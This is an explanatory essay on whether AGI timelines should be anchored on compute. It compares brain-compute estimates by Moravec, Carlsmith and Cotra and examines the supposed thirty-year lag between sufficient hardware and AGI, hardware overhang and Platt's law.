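# Should AGI Timelines Be Anchored on Compute? The Claim That Capability Will Lag by Decades

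## Compute, capability and the lag between them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Its arrival date can't be predicted directly from the current state of the science, so forecasters have looked for something easier to measure, usually computing power, or "compute". Compute has a price and a long record of growth, and the human brain is an obvious benchmark for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts I. J. Good's 1970 projection that a machine of human ability would arrive in 1993, give or take ten years, which he based on an estimate of the brain's size and the trend towards smaller components. Critics of the method answer that a fast enough computer still needs a program, which could come decades later, or thirty years or more on the strongest version of the claim.

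In May 2008 Roadrunner, a supercomputer IBM built for Los Alamos National Laboratory, passed 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. TOP500 (2008), the ranking of the world's fastest computers, listed it as the first to do so. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and concluded that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not enough to do tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. If so, hardware powerful enough to match a brain has existed since 2008. That leaves open why AGI did not arrive with the hardware and how long the lag might be.

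### Counting operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. A FLOP count measures the total amount of computation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

AI systems use compute both for training and for running the trained model. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network performs well. Forecasters give training compute as a total, in FLOP. Running the trained model takes far less compute, and speed is often the more useful measure because the answer has to come in reasonable time. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

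Suppose a brain works at 10^15 FLOP/s. In a billion (10^9) seconds, a little under 32 years, it performs 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP, which is the common estimate of the computation behind a human's learning up to adulthood. Roadrunner matched that speed, but if it had started on 10^24 FLOP in June 2008, it would still be running today and would finish in about 2039. Part of the answer to the puzzle is therefore that a computer fast enough to run a mind can be far too slow to train one.

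What a computer can run depends on its memory as well as its speed. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strength of every connection. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program rebuilt the simulated anatomy at every time step. Raw speed and useful capacity also differ in current data centres. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put one year's growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times and growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times, using an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

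### Threshold, requirement and lag

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of compute that someone proposes as enough for AGI, such as 10^15 FLOP/s to run it or 10^24 FLOP to train it. The compute requirement is the amount AGI would actually need with the methods known in a given year. Nobody knows that amount, and it falls whenever researchers find a way to get the same result with less compute. The lag is the number of years between hardware reaching the threshold and AGI arriving.

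Training AGI may take far more compute than a human brain uses to learn. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, compares two estimates: the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's figure of 10^24 FLOP for a human upbringing, and Tom Davidson's median of 10^36 FLOP for training AGI, which is a trillion times as much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supposes a smaller gap. If a training run of about 10^29 FLOP produced a model as capable as a person, the model would have learned 100,000 times less efficiently than the person did. These training figures are guesses, made before anyone had built such a system. The brain is proof that some method can reach human ability with a brain's compute, but not that engineers have that method or anything close to it.

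The lag can even be negative. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) allows that people could write better software than the brain's, in which case human-level AI could run on worse hardware than the brain's and arrive before hardware reaches the threshold.

### Which threshold, whose money, which AGI

The claim that software will trail hardware by thirty years has no definite meaning until its author specifies which compute threshold the thirty years are counted from, who must be able to afford that much compute, and what kind of AGI marks the end of the lag.

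The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a whole human brain is still in use; *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) takes it as a benchmark, with 10^14 for the parts that do the thinking. Someone who expects AGI to come from copying the brain in detail will need a much higher figure. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that a moderately detailed simulation of every neuron would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, which xAI opened in 2024. Using that estimate instead of 10^15 FLOP/s moves the start of the lag sixteen years later, from 2008 to 2024.

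The start of the lag also depends on price. Roadrunner, the 2008 machine, belonged to a national laboratory. By 2020, on Carlsmith's figures, a chip that does 10^14 FLOP/s cost about $10,000, so a university group could have put together 10^15 FLOP/s for about $100,000 in chips. (Roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) predicted fairly accurately that cheap machines would have brain-level hardware in the 2020s.) The lag should be counted from around 2020 if the missing ideas will come from thousands of people tinkering, and from 2008 if they will come from one giant project.

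AI Impacts counts hardware as human-level when it does a brain's operations for no more than a person costs, roughly $100 an hour, which allows about $2.6 million for a machine that lasts three years. It also assumes a faster brain than Carlsmith does, at 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Its simplest calculation dates such hardware to between 2003 and 2058. AI Impacts warns against reading much into the exact width of that range, but even without uncertainty about software, the starting date for any lag is uncertain by more than the thirty years in dispute.

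The endpoint of the lag also varies between forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight targets that people have forecast as AGI or something near it. (Language models drafted most of this RAND review, and its human authors checked it.) The targets include doing most economically valuable work at human level and matching the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Cotra's well-known model forecasts a different sort of target, transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky defined in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

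The choice is worth decades. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires that firms actually deploy the machines, it was 2116. Subtracting each starting date from each finishing date gives the lag in years:

| Clock starts when | AGI in 2026 | Better than people at every task, 2047 | Full automation of labour, 2116 |
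|---|---|---|---|
| the largest project has 10^15 FLOP/s (2008) | 18 | 39 | 108 |
| about $100,000 of chips give 10^15 FLOP/s (2020) | 6 | 27 | 96 |
| the largest clusters could run a detailed brain simulation (2024) | 2 | 23 | 92 |

Three people could agree on 2047 and still disagree about whether the lag is longer than thirty years.

The 2026 column is there because some people think AGI already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, did define AGI, as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual work done on a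 computer. He judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there, with important gaps in many tasks.

Others set a different bar. When a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the reply of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. The lag has ended by Brockman's standard, so anyone can calculate its length, but it continues by LeCun's.

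People sometimes bring a different delay into this argument, the one between a capability's first appearance and its wide use and economic effects. Sarma and colleagues illustrate the distinction with electrification, which American factories took two to four decades to turn into higher productivity across whole sectors. Such delays come after AGI. They may well be long, but they are not evidence of how far software lags behind hardware.

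### A shortage of compute is not a lag

Two forecasters can both predict AGI in 2060 for different reasons. One thinks AGI needs more compute than anybody will own before then. The other thinks the machines are already big enough but nobody knows what to run on them, so only this forecaster believes capability lags behind compute.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the growth of compute may slow because larger build-outs take longer to complete and investors unsure of their returns won't pay for everything at once. AI progress may then slow too. Someone who finds this convincing should expect AGI later, even if they have no opinion on whether it requires ideas we don't yet have.

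Compute is plainly not the obstacle to simulating the nematode *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Modern graphics chips have enough computing power to simulate them, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Yet in 2020, 34 years after the map, Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. The comparison with AGI is loose, because AGI need not copy any animal and the obstacle for the worm is probably missing measurements as much as missing ideas. But it shows that a lag of more than thirty years is possible in a problem that looks small.

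Some people think that we already have enough computing power to run an AGI, as we do for the worm, but don't yet know how to build one. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes put 75% on a single high-end gaming card of January 2023 being enough to run a human-level AGI, once somebody knows how to build one and has spent a few years making it efficient. A commenter objected that such a card reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication, whereas the operations in a brain are sparse. The objection seems fair, and it would raise the number of cards needed, but the method would still be missing.

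Whether we call the gap a shortage of compute or a lag in capability depends on the threshold, though. Suppose Davidson's 10^36 FLOP is right for today's methods. The largest training runs passed the brain's 10^24 some years ago, so by that threshold the world has plenty of compute and lacks an efficient method. If the threshold is 10^36, it has a method but far too little compute. Carlsmith makes a related point about training, which turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. A forecast that includes the compute needed for training therefore already quantifies part of the difficulty of the software, unlike the older comparisons of computers with brains.

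Whether compute or ideas are holding AGI back also affects what happens once it arrives. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg summarised a talk he had given with Carl Shulman. They argued that if compute is the bottleneck, the first AGI will take nearly all the hardware its builders can afford, leaving little for copies. If ideas are the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving during the wait, and when the program works there is a "hardware overhang", enough spare computing power to run many copies at once.

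The overhang could be large. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, each of which does roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision AI work uses. If anyone had a program as efficient as a brain, then on Carlsmith's estimate these chips could run something like fifteen million programs of human ability, provided they had enough memory.

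### Where people stand

Some forecasters hold that software follows hardware within a few years, because ample compute makes the remaining problems easier. Others hold that software is a separate, slower problem that faster machines do little to solve. A third view is that compute can set bounds on the date of AGI but can't determine it.

Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* presents the disagreement between the first two views as a dialogue. "Shorty" says that once people can train a network as big as a brain for as long as a human lifetime, the details shouldn't take more than a few years. "Longs" replies that nobody knows what the key variables are, and that evolution needed billions of generations to find the design. Kokotajlo's precedent for Shorty's view is powered flight, which came at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight, so there was almost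 no lag. He calls this weak evidence, and a single invention can hardly be more than that, especially since the worm example suggests the opposite.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil, usually considered an optimist about hardware, acknowledged on Edge that enough hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the processing power a dollar buys doubled about every year. He still expected the software to be developed, because researchers can study how the brain works.

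Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, thought most possibilities lie between hardware being nearly everything and the brain holding big algorithmic secrets that no feasible amount of computation could replace. Across that range, she thought human-level AI was disproportionately likely to arrive when human-level hardware does. Carlsmith is more guarded, writing that even if his best guesses about the brain are right, it doesn't follow that AI as capable as a brain will appear "anytime soon".

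## The hardware argument and the thirty-year figure

The older comparisons of computers with brains mostly followed one pattern. A forecaster extended the falling price of computing until a cheap machine matched the brain, then allowed some years for the software. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set this reasoning out in numbered steps and attributed versions of it to Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. They presented the paper at a conference in Munich, and Sandberg summarised the talk on his blog the next day. In *Why early singularities are softer* he called it the "hardware argument":

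1. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, will produce cheap processors as powerful as a human brain by, for example, 2040.
2. Once such processors are cheap, developers will need at most another 30 years to build human-level AI.
3. That AI will set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing pace.

The conclusion is an intelligence explosion by 2070.

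In the paper's abstract, Shulman and Sandberg allowed less time for the software. They wrote that cheap hardware would arrive within several decades, that the software would probably follow within two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Both versions are consistent with a hardware date of 2040, so the ten-year difference between 2060 and 2070 comes from the time allowed for software.

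Twenty and thirty years are both upper limits on how long software will trail hardware. A person who accepts the premise about software can expect AI the year after the hardware, and Shulman and Sandberg were describing people who did expect AI. Anyone who claims that software will trail hardware by thirty years or more rejects the premise and treats its maximum as a minimum. A person can also reject the premise by making the more modest claim that cheap hardware is very weak evidence of when the software will come.

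### What Moravec predicted

Moravec put the clearest numbers on the argument, and people still disagree about what he predicted. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that a humanlike computer needs 10 teraops, or 10^13 operations a second. In *The Universal Robot*, he equated that with ten thousand Cray 2s, a leading supercomputer of the time. He wrote in *Mind Children* that if prices kept falling at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would have this power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

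Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) includes a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec projects strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". Yudkowsky uses this as a precedent for later forecasts that he thinks will fail too. In the comments, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this uncharitable and probably a misreading. He thought Moravec had meant something like 2010 to 2030, with broad error bars. The writer Gwern, discussing Moravec's 1998 article, read him as predicting only the hardware, without committing to how long researchers would need to make use of it. Yudkowsky replied that by 1998 Moravec might have been updating a forecast that had already started to look wrong.

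The book mostly contradicts Yudkowsky here. Its 2010 date is for a $10 million supercomputer and assumes that the price trend would continue. Kokotajlo went back to the book during the same discussion and found two later dates. It predicts a personal computer with human-equivalent power in forty years (2028) and machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty (by 2038). Moravec also believed that progress in AI depends on the computers most researchers can get, and most researchers weren't going to have their own $10 million machine in 2010.

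Moravec made the same point about money in 1998, after raising his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14 operations a second. He expected the biggest supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within a decade, but he didn't think anyone would use one to imitate a single person when "inexpensive original-model humans" were available by the million. He thought AI would have to wait until equivalent hardware cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030.

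In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec whether AI progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one anybody has. Moravec replied that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" and illustrated this with a small model. A thousand researchers each have a workstation that costs $100,000 a year, and the computing power this money buys doubles annually. They succeed in year 20, when the workstations reach the power of a brain. If their sponsor instead keeps only ten researchers and gives each a $10 million machine, the hardware is ready in year 14, though Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then.

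The lag is zero with the thousand researchers because Moravec assumed they would make all the necessary discoveries while waiting for the hardware. Hanson replied that a complete model would have to include the number of trials required and the rate at which people and machines can run them. He also noted that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec's model illustrates his view but gives no independent reason to believe it.

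Gwern's reading is too cautious, since Moravec did give dates for AI itself, though inconsistent ones. In the exchange with his critics he mentioned working "towards AI around 2020". In the 1998 article he expected machines to match the last human skills, such as social interaction, within another half century, or by about 2048. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999) he expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. He mentioned 2020 only in an aside about why he wasn't campaigning for a crash programme, so 2040 is probably the best single statement of his view in those years. That would be about ten years after the cheap hardware was expected.

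His hardware forecasts did well. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, noted that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations a second. That met the 1988 forecast for a $10 million machine several years early. But his threshold had risen from 10^12 in 1974 to 10^13 in 1988 and 10^14 by 1998. The expected date of an affordable machine stayed near 2030 because computing got cheaper faster than he had expected. In 2004 he recalled predicting a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, but the forecast in the book was $1,000 by 2030.

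### Vinge and Bostrom

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) relied largely on the hardware trend when he wrote that he would be surprised to see greater-than-human intelligence before 2005 or after 2030. But he thought the software would probably take "lots of false starts and experimentation", in which case self-aware machines would appear only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

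Vinge didn't say how many years that would take, but he reported on a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window leaves up to 28 years for the software if the hardware arrived in 2002, but if it arrives in 2032, AI would have to come slightly before it. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could have left the machines of 1992 short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge thought that if they were right, superhuman AI might never come.

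In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated software as something to be developed while hardware improved. He put the brain at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, which the best supercomputers would reach somewhere between 2004 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access to such machines. For the software, he looked to neuroscience. The outer layer of the brain seems to be general-purpose tissue (in newborn ferrets, the hearing area can learn to respond to sight), so he thought a few learning rules might explain most of what it does. He offered "a wild guess" that finding them would take fifteen years, until about 2012.

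The software could be ready before the hardware on these dates. Sandberg's phrase "within 30 years" of cheap hardware obscures this possibility because it covers only the work left when the hardware arrives. Decades of research may already have gone into the problem by then, so a short lag doesn't imply that the software was easy.

In a 2005 postscript to his paper, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 operations a second and that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. In a 2008 postscript, he clarified that he had outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the probability of that happening by then at less than 50%.

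Subtracting the hardware dates from the AI dates gives the lag that each forecast allows:

| Forecast | Hardware matches the brain | Human-level or better AI | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988, $10 million machine | before 2010 | by 2038 | about 28 |
| Moravec, 1988, $1,000 machine | by 2030 | by 2038 | about 8 |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2002 to 2032 | 2005 to 2030 | at most 28 |
| Bostrom's case, 1998, best supercomputer | 2004 to 2024 | by 2033 | at most 9 to 29 |
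| Moravec, 1998–99, best supercomputer | about 2008 | by 2040 | about 32 |
| Moravec, 1998–99, $1,000 machine | before 2030 | by 2040 | about 10 |
| Shulman and Sandberg's abstract, 2010 | about 2040 | before 2060 | at most 20 |
| Sandberg's summary, 2010 | about 2040 | by 2070 | at most 30 |

Moravec could have agreed that capability would lag thirty years behind the first big enough supercomputer and still have expected AI by 2040. A thirty-year lag is pessimistic only if it is counted from the arrival of cheap hardware, as Sandberg's is.

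### Objections to the premise about software

The objection that ideas are scarcer than hardware predates these forecasts. Moravec recalled that in the early 1970s his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed existing computers were already sufficient. McCarthy thought the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, and jokingly estimated that it would need two Newtons and three Einsteins to make them. If he was right about the computers, the lag between sufficient hardware and AGI had already passed thirty years by the early 2000s.

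Moravec considered that view plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing". In *Ripples and Puddles* he pointed out that human eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data a second, enough to overwhelm any computer of the time before it had interpreted anything. This is a good reply to McCarthy about the machines of the 1970s, but it doesn't help much against someone who grants that those machines were too small and says that today's are big enough but lack the right program.

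Sandberg names three critics who attacked the premise in this later form: the computer scientist Jaron Lanier in 2000, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in 2008 and the philosopher David Chalmers in 2010. He sums up their complaint as "just having amazing hardware doesn't tell us how to use it". He doesn't credit any of them with a prediction of thirty years or more, and the complaint doesn't imply one, because it only removes a reason to expect AI soon after the hardware arrives.

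Sandberg and Shulman found that faster hardware had clearly helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but that software improvements often produced bigger gains. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. They suspected that AI depends on rare inventions which extra researchers can't speed up much. The comparison between hardware growth and machine intelligence is rough, because there is no comparable scale for measuring intelligence.

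In the *Peer Commentary* on Moravec's article, the physicist Włodzisław Duch cited the fifth-generation computer project as a precedent. Its planners emphasised how many logical inferences per second their machines would perform, but "not much came out" of it. Duch wrote that speed is necessary, but so is the right structure. Moravec replied that people underrated scale. He argued that a human brain is only about a thousand times the size of a mouse's, whereas AI had been trying to match people with computers a hundred million times too weak.

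Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, went further than Sandberg's three critics by giving a date, arguing against Kurzweil that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs his argument, the software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought understanding the brain would take too long because each level researchers uncover leads to a more complicated one. He expected duplication to fail without that understanding, since even a good scan doesn't show how the parts behave. He thought AI built from scratch was far off, and he saw no sign that research was accelerating.

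If there is no AGI by 2045, the lag will be more than 37 years counting from Roadrunner in 2008, or more than 25 counting from the $100,000 of chips available in 2020. Allen's position is therefore close to the thirty-year claim, though he was disputing a date and never stated a lag. He and Kurzweil agreed that software matters, and Kurzweil considered it "even more critical" than hardware. They disagreed about how fast the understanding would grow.

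AI Impacts found this the weak part of Allen's case. He called progress slow and the distance great without measuring either, which makes it hard to tell whether progress will be too slow to reach AGI by a particular year. Today's language models make his argument harder to sustain, because their developers built them from scratch without needing a theory of the brain. AGI could therefore arrive before 2045 even if everything Allen said about neuroscience is true.

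### What a late AGI would find waiting

The hardware overhang grows every year that the program is missing, so a long lag would be less reassuring than it might seem.

Suppose a computer that could run one human-level AI costs $1 million today, and nobody has the program. If the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, doubling roughly every two years, it will grow by a factor of 1.4^30, or about 24,000, in thirty years. The first team to find the program could then run about 24,000 copies on $1 million of hardware, or about $40 per copy. After the abstract's twenty years, the factor would be about 840. The growth rate matters as much as the length of the wait, since at 1.2 times a year the factor after thirty years would be only about 240.

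The team could also use some of the surplus to run the program faster. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, argued that if software is the bottleneck, then by the time the program exists there may be enough hardware to run it at far more than human speed.

Shulman and Sandberg concluded from the overhang that a late AGI should bring a sharper takeoff than an early one. An early AGI would have little spare hardware and could grow only as its builders got more chips. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for an AGI that is both late and gradual. He also considered a late AGI dangerous, because most societies would be unprepared for a breakthrough after years of disappointment and there would be little time to make the systems safe. He mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as one remedy, but questioned whether anyone would want to do it.

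The argument about late AGI assumes that the program, once found, needs no more compute than the original threshold. If its first version is a thousand times less efficient than a brain, the hardware could run only 24 copies instead of the 24,000. If AGI is late because it needs an enormous amount of compute, there may be no surplus. A late and gradual takeoff is therefore consistent with a shortage of compute, but not with a long lag during which hardware steadily improves.

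The claim that an early AGI would have little hardware to spare has a problem too, because training a model takes much more compute than running it. Moravec saw this in 1998, when he imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, that would train a program and copy it into many robots. With today's methods the ratio could be far larger. A cluster that completed a 10^29 FLOP training run in a hundred days would perform about 10^22 FLOP/s. If the finished model needed 10^15 FLOP/s, the same cluster could run more than ten million copies, memory permitting. So even an AGI that arrived with no lag could have a large hardware overhang.

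### Platt's law

Thirty years also appears in Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt. Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Bio Anchors* states the law as a rule that forecasters always expect strong AI thirty years from when they are writing. In 1993, Vinge predicted superhuman AI within thirty years and reported Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. Vinge gave calendar dates so that nobody could accuse him of pushing the date back.

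Platt's law is about the time between a forecast and the predicted arrival of AGI, whereas the lag starts when the hardware is ready. Someone who predicts in 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2056 fits Platt's law exactly. The implied lag is 48 years if they think hardware was sufficient in 2008, but six years if they think it won't be sufficient until 2050. Sandberg's version of the hardware argument has a lag of up to thirty years, but its predicted date is sixty years after he wrote.

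A habit of answering "thirty years" would be a reason to distrust the forecasts, but it wouldn't show how long software takes once the hardware exists. The forecasts also vary quite a bit around thirty years, and Alexander concedes that the law "isn't exact". Good's 1970 projection was 23 years ahead, Vinge's was 12 to 37, and Moravec's in 1999 was 41. Forecasts have since become shorter. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a follow-up on the same blog, puts the current discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with later dates mostly coming from people who expect today's approach to AI to fail.

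## How much compute counts as enough

Proposed thresholds range from about 10^13 to 10^21 operations per second for running a mind, and from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP for training one. Depending on which threshold is chosen, the lag between having enough compute and having AGI either began more than twenty years ago or hasn't begun.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, derived his figure of 10^14 operations a second from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

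1. A million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so a computer needs 10^9 instructions a second to match a retina.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^5 × 10^9 = 10^14 instructions a second.

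The multiplication by 100,000 assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does about as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina, although the retina has one specialised job. The figure of 100 instructions is enough only if the retina does nothing more than detect edges and movement.

Moravec checked his figure against chess. By his measure, chess machines reached world-champion level with about a thirtieth of a human's processing power, and he thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could use his brain for chess with only a thirtieth of its full efficiency. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, so the same explanation would have fit if the machines had needed a third of a brain or a three-hundredth.

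Carlsmith also looked at estimates that scale up from one part of the brain, but gave them less weight than estimates based on the brain's cells. He estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another, and that each passes a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. He thinks it plausible that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match what the brain does. The low end of that range equals one operation per signal at the lowest signal count, and the high end equals 50 per signal at the highest.

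Nobody knows how many operations a signal needs. Carlsmith found that experts' answers depend a lot on their default assumptions. Some accept a simple model of the nerve cell until evidence shows that it leaves something out, while others assume that all the chemistry matters until shown otherwise. More data may not settle this soon. Carlsmith describes a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, which they could observe and manipulate completely. They found interesting structure in the data but no meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

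Carlsmith estimated an upper limit on the compute needed by combining the brain's energy supply with Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but overall he thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain's abilities requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

Even that figure is now nearly within reach. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. At about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, that is 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s in total. So on almost any of these estimates, a machine fast enough to run a mind already exists, provided its memory and communication links can keep up.

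### One lifetime of learning

The simplest training threshold is the compute a human brain uses in about 32 years at 10^15 FLOP/s, which comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, derives the same number but doubts that anyone could train a transformative model with so little compute using 2020 methods. She multiplies it by 1,000, to 10^27 FLOP, and calls the factor somewhat arbitrary.

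Cotra's main reason for raising the estimate is the amount of experience existing models needed. GPT-3 trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, played for about ten thousand lifetimes. She also cites a brief investigation in which Christiano found that human technologies tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. She thinks a lifetime of learning is more like making a mind than running one.

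Babies may also be born with useful knowledge about faces, language and physical objects. This is a serious problem for the 10^24 figure, which includes only the computation a person's brain does after birth and leaves out the evolution that came before it.

AI developers first passed a training run of 10^24 FLOP between GPT-3 in 2020 (roughly 10^23) and GPT-4 in 2023 (about 2 × 10^25). Epoch AI reports that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would put the crossing in 2021 or 2022. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in its data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about thirty such models by the start of 2027, each trained with at least a hundred times a human's lifetime compute.

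As of September 2026, the largest known training run listed by Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year after that model came out in July 2025, it would have reached almost 4 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026. There may well be larger runs, because companies often keep these figures private and outsiders have to infer them. For example, Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and labelled the estimate low-precision. Such an estimate can show roughly when training runs crossed a compute threshold, but it would be circular to use it as evidence that more compute produces better scores.

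Cotra later raises her median for the lifetime threshold again, to about 10^28 FLOP, because by 2020 no company had built a model that would transform the economy. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and many companies could have afforded to spend far more on such a model. She therefore gives essentially no chance to requirements below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and a reduced chance to anything up to 10^27.

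This is a reasonable argument about the methods of 2020, which Cotra is asking about. It can't show that 10^24 FLOP would be too little with better methods.

### Horizon length

Cotra puts most of her weight on thresholds based on the size of the neural network rather than the length of a human life. She expects a transformative model to run at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she thinks human designs are less efficient than natural ones.

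Cotra uses the speed to estimate the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input, and matching human reading speeds and reaction times requires processing 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. The model would need between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She settles on about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

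How much training a model needs depends on how quickly it can learn from its mistakes. Cotra describes this with the "effective horizon length", which is how much data a model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change made it better or worse (her definition is quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*). She measures it in subjective seconds, meaning seconds of experience at human speed. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word, whereas a model learning to run a company might have to wait years to learn whether its decisions were good.

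The formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's speed, H is the horizon in seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of horizon-length samples the model needs. Cotra's worked example uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. It concerns a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, which she guesses would need a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's. It would have about 3 × 10^9 parameters, run at 10^11 FLOP/s and need an hour of play to show whether it was learning well. The formula gives about 6.5 × 10^10 samples and a total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020. (Cotra's printed sum has 10^11 where the number of parameters belongs, but her answer is right for 3 × 10^9.)

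For the transformative model, the same values of K and α give about 6.5 × 10^14 samples. If each lasts a year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, the total is 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^38 FLOP. Cotra combined whole ranges for these quantities instead of single values, and her medians are:

- Short horizon, typically about 32 seconds: 10^31 FLOP.
- Medium horizon, typically about nine hours: 3 × 10^34 FLOP.
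- Long horizon, typically about a year: 10^38 FLOP.

Multiplying the middle values gives results seven to twenty times as large as her short and medium figures. That gap is small compared with the factor of ten million between the shortest and longest horizons.

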